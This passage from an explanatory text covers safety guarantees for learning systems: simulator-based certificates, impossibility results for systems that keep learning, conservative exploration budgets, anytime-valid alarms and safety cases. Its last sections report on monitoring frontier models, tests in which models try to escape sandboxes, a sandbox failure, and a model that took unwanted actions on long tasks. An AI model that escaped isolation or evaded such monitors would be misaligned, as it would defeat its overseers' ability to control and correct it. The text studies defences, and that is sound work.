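With δ = 0.05 and α = 0.01, this is 19% for 1,000 rollouts and 90% for 10,000. It rises because more rollouts shrink the margin ε, which was covering the simulator's error.

To account for α, the developer replaces ε with ε + α in the bounds for the mean and the CVaR, and τ with τ + α in the bound for a quantile. For the failure rate, the developer adds α to the bound itself. With α = 0.01, the bound of 0.3% from 1,000 rollouts without a failure becomes 1.3%, and no number of simulated rollouts can bring it below 1%. Vincent and colleagues tested tolerances of up to 15 percentage points on the simulated ant by varying the uncertainty in its starting position. The bounds held at the stated confidence level whenever the actual difference was within the tolerance.

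The developer still has to know α and cannot learn it from simulated data. Vincent and colleagues acknowledge that choosing it may be difficult. The developer could estimate α from real episodes, but about 300 of them without a failure are enough to bound the failure rate at 1% without a simulator. The adjusted bound is therefore most useful when the developer has other evidence about the simulator's accuracy, such as measurements from earlier robots of the same type.

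A certificate also covers only what the developer measured. Vincent and colleagues allow for a separate safety measure, such as whether a robot stayed upright or avoided a collision. They recommend testing safety first and then using new rollouts to bound the cost. The safety test catches violations of the developer's written rules, but not harm that those rules don't describe.

Finally, the certificate applies only to the policy that was tested. Further training voids it, and so can a switch to software that computes slightly different token probabilities. A weaker guarantee still holds if the change is small. If the total variation distance between the old and new policies' distributions over whole episodes is at most 0.01, the bound of 0.3% again becomes 1.3%.

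## Systems that keep learning after deployment

A certificate covers one fixed policy, so it no longer applies once a system that learns during use updates that policy. Testing each new version helps only with conditions that the tests include. More data cannot remove this limit, because the system may meet a situation that its data contain no information about.

### Two environments with the same past

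Suppose the walking robot now delivers parcels in a warehouse and learns from every delivery. After 10,000 deliveries, the owner opens a ramp with an unfamiliar surface. Consider two warehouses that differ only in which gait works on the ramp. In warehouse A, a fast gait gets the robot up and a slow gait makes it slide back and fall. In warehouse B, the slow gait works and the fast one fails.

1. The robot's choices depend only on its program, its past observations and its random numbers.
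2. Until the robot first steps onto the ramp, every series of observations is equally likely in A and in B.
3. The robot therefore chooses the fast gait with the same probability p in both warehouses.
4. The fast gait succeeds only in A and the slow gait only in B.

The robot fails with probability 1 − p in A and p in B. These add up to 1, so at least one of them is 50% or more. No learning algorithm can therefore guarantee a failure probability below 50% in both warehouses. With ten gaits and ten possible warehouses, each of which requires a different gait, the failure probability is at least 90% in at least one warehouse.

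A million earlier deliveries would not change this result. The margin in Hoeffding's inequality shrinks with more data because good and bad policies produce different results, which become easier to tell apart. Here both warehouses produce the same data, so any guarantee must exclude one of them by assumption. The argument also applies to a ramp the robot has used for years, if a new coating tomorrow could reverse which gait works.

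When a policy is fixed and its environment doesn't change, the risk of meeting something new can be measured. If a delivery robot makes 10,000 independent deliveries without meeting an unfamiliar surface, the 95% upper confidence bound on the chance of meeting one on the next delivery is 0.03%. This bound no longer applies if the robot keeps learning, because each update can change where it goes.

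*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* describes the same problem for policies learned from recorded data. The *concentrability coefficient* measures how well the data cover the states a new policy would visit. When it is infinite, no method can reliably improve the policy without further assumptions.

### Limits on change, and mistakes that can be undone

One common assumption is *bounded drift*, which means that conditions change only slowly. Suppose the robot's success rate can change by at most v from one delivery to the next, whether the cause is the warehouse or the robot's own updates. The operator estimates the current rate from the last w deliveries. On average these are about w/2 deliveries old, so the rate may have dropped by vw/2 since then. At any given time, the lower confidence bound is

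L = p̂ − √(ln(1/δ) / (2w)) − vw/2.

A longer window reduces the error from chance but increases the error from old data. If v is one percentage point per 1,000 deliveries and δ = 0.05, the best window is about 2,500 deliveries, and the total margin stays at 3.7 points however long the robot works. If the rate can change 100 times as fast, the best window is about 114 deliveries and the margin is 17 points.

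The operator can limit the drift that comes from updates by keeping each new policy close to the last one. Nobody can use past data to confirm a limit on the drift that comes from changes in the environment, because an environment that has changed slowly for a year can still change suddenly tomorrow, for example when a floor gets a new coating.

A system that learns by trial and error must also be able to recover from its mistakes. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) assumes *ergodicity*, meaning that the system can eventually get from any state to any other under every policy. The paper's bound depends on the longest average time this can take. If a robot can break its leg and never walk again, that time is infinite and the guarantee no longer holds. The ordinary algorithm that the paper builds on requires only that some policy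 leads back. The paper leaves open whether its stronger assumption is necessary.

A *trusted fallback* is a policy that performs acceptably in every environment the guarantee covers. In the warehouse, the robot could stop at the bottom of the ramp and call a worker. This resolves the dilemma because stopping is acceptable in both A and B, but the operator has to know that from a source other than the robot's data.

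A fallback must also work from the state in which it takes over. Rules that can drive a car safely from the start of a journey may not be able to recover it from a skid. The decision to switch can also be wrong. In Hu and colleagues' driving program, an error in comparing the learned policy with the hand-written rules could leave the worse one in control.

### A budget for exploration

*Conservative exploration* uses a trusted fallback as a baseline while the system learns. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, give the example of a fictional company that wants to experiment with its website but can never afford to fall more than 10% behind its usual revenue. The company's present website is the default arm of a bandit problem, with mean reward μ₀. If μ(s) is the mean reward of the arm chosen in round s, the algorithm must satisfy

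μ(1) + μ(2) + … + μ(t) ≥ (1 − α)μ₀t for every t,

where α is the share of revenue that the company can afford to lose. The *budget* is the left-hand side minus the right-hand side. Each round with the default arm adds αμ₀ to it.

Conservative UCB first uses an ordinary optimistic algorithm to select a candidate arm. It then calculates a lower confidence bound on what the budget would be after pulling that arm. If the bound is zero or more, it pulls the arm. Otherwise, it pulls the default.

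Suppose the default earns 0.5 per round and α = 0.1. Each default round adds 0.05 to the budget. A new arm might earn nothing, so one pull could reduce the budget by 0.45. The algorithm therefore has to use the default nine times before it can try the new arm once. If later results show that the new arm earns more than 0.45, pulling it no longer reduces the budget, and the algorithm can use it freely.

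With probability at least 1 − δ, the constraint holds in every round, and the regret is at most of order

√(nKL) + KL/(αμ₀),

for n rounds, K alternative arms and a logarithmic factor L. The first term is the regret of the ordinary algorithm, and the second is the price of caution. The second term hardly grows with n, so it matters little in a long run. A simpler method, which uses only the default until the budget can absorb any later losses, multiplies the regret by up to 1/(αμ₀) instead, or 20 in this example. Wu and colleagues also prove that an extra cost of order K/(αμ₀) is unavoidable in the worst case. If the company does not know the default's mean reward in advance, learning it raises one constant in the more detailed regret bound from 6 to 7.

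A second version of the method lets the other arms' rewards change in any way between 0 and 1, even adversarially, while the default arm always gives a reward of exactly μ₀. The algorithm tries another arm only if the total reward so far would satisfy the constraint even if the next reward were zero. Because this check uses the rewards actually received, the constraint holds with certainty. A fully reliable default therefore removes the need to limit drift in the other arms, although the reward lost to caution rises to order KL²/(αμ₀)². The guarantee is lost if the default can change too, for example because customers grow tired of the old website.

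### Why states make caution harder

In a bandit problem, returning to the baseline always adds to the budget. Garcelon and colleagues point out that it may not in reinforcement learning, because exploration can leave the system in a state where even the baseline does badly. An action that looks safe for one step can therefore lead to a state from which the system cannot make up the lost reward.

They considered several ways to write the constraint. Requiring the rewards actually earned to stay above the baseline's is impossible, because even an optimal policy can be unlucky. Another option is to compare expected rewards, averaged over everything the learning algorithm might have done. But the operator sees only one run, so there is no reliable way to estimate that average. They therefore take the sequence of policies that this run chose and require, at every time t,

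expected reward of that sequence up to t ≥ (1 − α) × expected reward of the baseline up to t.

Their algorithm, CUCRL2, estimates how the environment works and proposes an optimistic policy. It then calculates pessimistic estimates of the performance of the proposed policy and the learned policies it has already used. It adopts the proposal only if the constraint holds under these estimates, and otherwise follows the baseline. This assumes that the company knows the baseline's performance from past use.

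The constraint holds at every step with high probability, and the regret over T steps is still of order √T. The time spent on the baseline can also grow like √T in a task that never resets, but if the task consists of fixed-length episodes, the number of baseline episodes grows only logarithmically.

Garcelon and colleagues tested CUCRL2 on a simulated shop that decides each month how much stock to order. The best policy earned 0.603 per step and the baseline earned 0.565. In results averaged over 100 runs, CUCRL2 never broke the constraint during the first 15,000 steps, while the same algorithm without the constraint often broke it, especially for small α.

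The proofs for CUCRL2 need a finite set of states. *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Daoudi, Formoso and colleagues, 2023) proves a similar guarantee for continuous states, using importance sampling to check the constraint. It also adapts the approach to deep networks and supports that version with experiments.

### How a good record permits a collapse

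The constraint covers total reward since the start, so a system that has done well for a long time can then do very badly without violating it. If the baseline completes 90% of deliveries and α = 0.1, the system's overall completion rate must stay above 81%. A learned policy that completes 95% adds an average of 0.14 per delivery to the budget for poor performance, and a policy that always fails subtracts 0.81 per delivery.

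| Deliveries at 95% | Budget | Deliveries at 0% before the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 140 | 172 |
| 10,000 | 1,400 | 1,728 |
| 1,000,000 | 140,000 | 172,839 |

Conservative exploration therefore protects best at the beginning, when the budget is small. Later, almost any new policy passes the check, so the constraint no longer prevents a sudden collapse. The regret bound still limits the total loss, but it doesn't determine when the loss happens.

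Checking less often weakens the protection further. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) considers a manager who verifies performance only at fixed checkpoints, perhaps every few days. If the robot makes 1,000 deliveries between checks and starts with no surplus over the baseline, it could fail 100 times in a row, match the baseline on the other 900 and still pass.

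*Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (2023) requires the policy in every episode to have an expected return close to the baseline's or better, however well earlier episodes went. If the tolerance is nine percentage points below the baseline's 90%, the robot's policy must have at least an 81% chance of completing each delivery. This rules out a late collapse as long as the algorithm's estimates remain valid. If the floor changes, the algorithm may still use old data to estimate a high return for a policy that now makes the robot fall every time.

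An operator could also apply the original constraint only to the last 1,000 deliveries. After a long period at 95%, the robot could then fail at most 147 times in a row. The proofs above do not cover this rule, but it would stop the permitted collapse from growing as the system ages.

### An alarm that works at any time

If the environment may change without warning, the operator has to monitor the results. Repeating an ordinary significance test after every delivery would eventually cause a false alarm, for the reason given earlier. An *anytime-valid* test keeps the total chance of a false alarm below a chosen limit, however often the operator checks the results.

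A simple version compares two explanations of the data, a healthy robot with a 95% success rate and a degraded one with 80%. The test starts with a score of 1. After each success it multiplies the score by 0.80/0.95, or 0.84, and after each failure by 0.20/0.05, or 4. For a healthy robot, the average multiplier is

0.95 × (0.80/0.95) + 0.05 × 4 = 1.

The score of a healthy robot therefore does not grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 1,000 is at most 1 in 1,000, so the operator can raise an alarm at that level.

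This bound holds as long as each delivery's chance of success, given everything that happened before, is at least 95%. The deliveries do not have to be independent, nor the policy fixed, so the test suits a system that changes after every episode, unlike the certificates for fixed policies. If the robot's normal exploration takes its chance of success below 95%, the operator has to choose a lower healthy rate.

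When the success rate really falls to 80%, the logarithm of the score grows by an average of

0.8 ln(0.80/0.95) + 0.2 ln(4) ≈ 0.14

per delivery. The alarm level is ln 1,000 = 6.9, so detection takes about 6.9/0.14, or 50 deliveries. The middle column of the table gives this delay for three drops, each with a test designed for that drop.

| New success rate | Delay if the test starts at the drop | Delay after 10,000 healthy deliveries |
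|---|---|---|
| 80% | about 50 | about 180 |
| 90% | about 330 | about 1,200 |
| 93% | about 1,800 | about 6,700 |

Small drops take much longer to detect because the delay is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the drop. They can also cause more failures in total before the alarm. In the middle column, a fall to 80% causes about seven extra failures, and a fall to 93% causes about 37.

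The middle column understates the delay, because nobody knows when to start the test. The score shrinks while the robot is healthy. After 1,000 healthy deliveries it is typically around e⁻⁹⁴, and detecting a fall to 80% then takes about 720 deliveries instead of 50. Resetting the score to 1 whenever it drops below 1 keeps the delay near 50, but the 1 in 1,000 limit on the chance of a false alarm then no longer covers the robot's whole life. The method guarantees only that a healthy robot goes at least 1,000 deliveries, on average, before a false alarm.

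To keep the lifetime limit, the operator can start a new test before every delivery and add up the scores, weighting test k by 1/(k(k + 1)). These weights never add up to more than 1, so Ville's inequality still applies. A test that starts after 10,000 deliveries has a weight of about one in 100 million, and its score must grow to make up for this, which causes the longer delays in the last column.

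The operator also has to decide which drops matter. With the test for a fall to 80%, a robot whose success rate falls to 93% will probably never set off the alarm, because the test's score still tends to shrink. Running several tests for different drops and averaging their scores solves this problem, but the alarm takes slightly longer to go off.

Aleksandr Podkopaev and Aaditya Ramdas developed anytime-valid monitoring for deployed prediction models in *Tracking the Risk of a Deployed Model and Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2021). Their method raises an alarm only when the model's error grows by more than a tolerated amount, so harmless changes in the data do not trigger it.

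How long a delay lasts depends on how quickly results arrive. A robot that makes 20 deliveries a day would need about three months to collect 1,800 results. Cursor's suggestion model, which handles 400 million requests a day, would need less than half a second if every request produced a usable result. A hospital may have to wait months to learn whether a treatment worked, and the system keeps treating patients during that time.

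A monitor limits the length of a collapse but does not prevent one. If the robot starts to fall in every delivery, the score passes 1,000 after five falls at the earliest setting in the table, since 4⁵ = 1,024. Five falls may be acceptable if workers can pick the robot up and switch it to the baseline, but the alarm is useless if the first fall destroys the robot. The operator could instead let the system adapt to the new conditions, but a network that has trained for a long time may have lost some of its ability to learn.

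### Evidence from systems in use

Developers usually update modern language models in successive versions rather than after every episode, but they face the same problem of unfamiliar situations. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that was used internally. The model failed in ways that the tests before deployment had not captured. OpenAI paused access, used the failures to build new tests, improved the model's training and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions. It then restored limited access.

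This is a practical example of a model reaching states that the test data did not contain. Long tasks gave the model more opportunities to take unwanted actions, so tests on shorter tasks could not establish how it would behave on long ones. Because OpenAI had limited who could use the model, it could stop using it and repair it. The new tests cover the failures OpenAI found, but the argument about the two warehouses implies that they cannot cover every failure a later version might encounter.

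According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by November 2026 the company was monitoring its frontier models in most settings, including all internal uses that involved tools, and had decided to train them without live internet access. Isolating a model makes more of its mistakes recoverable, as long as the sandbox holds. OpenAI tests this by having its strongest models try to escape, and it doesn't rely on isolation alone because the Hugging Face incident in July showed that a sandbox can fail.

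### Safety cases for training runs

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally the documentation would amount to a *safety case*, though OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not the later use of the model.

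*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI extends the idea to training, where a model can already do harm if it escapes its test environment. Its guidelines include a live monitor that alerts a person on call and automatically pauses the run. By November, OpenAI said it had made safety cases part of its own process.

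Anyone who accepts the assumptions of a proved bound must also accept its conclusion, including the failure probability δ. A safety case, however, may combine proofs with test results, engineering records and expert judgement, so competent reviewers can disagree about whether it is strong enough. It usually has no overall δ. Ten pieces of evidence that all depend on the same monitor provide much less assurance than ten independent ones.

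A safety case can, however, address the assumptions that a theorem leaves unproven. Wu and colleagues prove that their algorithm stays within its budget if the default arm is reliable, but they don't show that any particular company's default is reliable. The company needs records of how the default performed, an account of what could change, and a plan for responding to such changes. For a training run, the developer would similarly have to argue that the isolation holds, that the monitor detects the relevant failures, and that pausing the run stops the harm.
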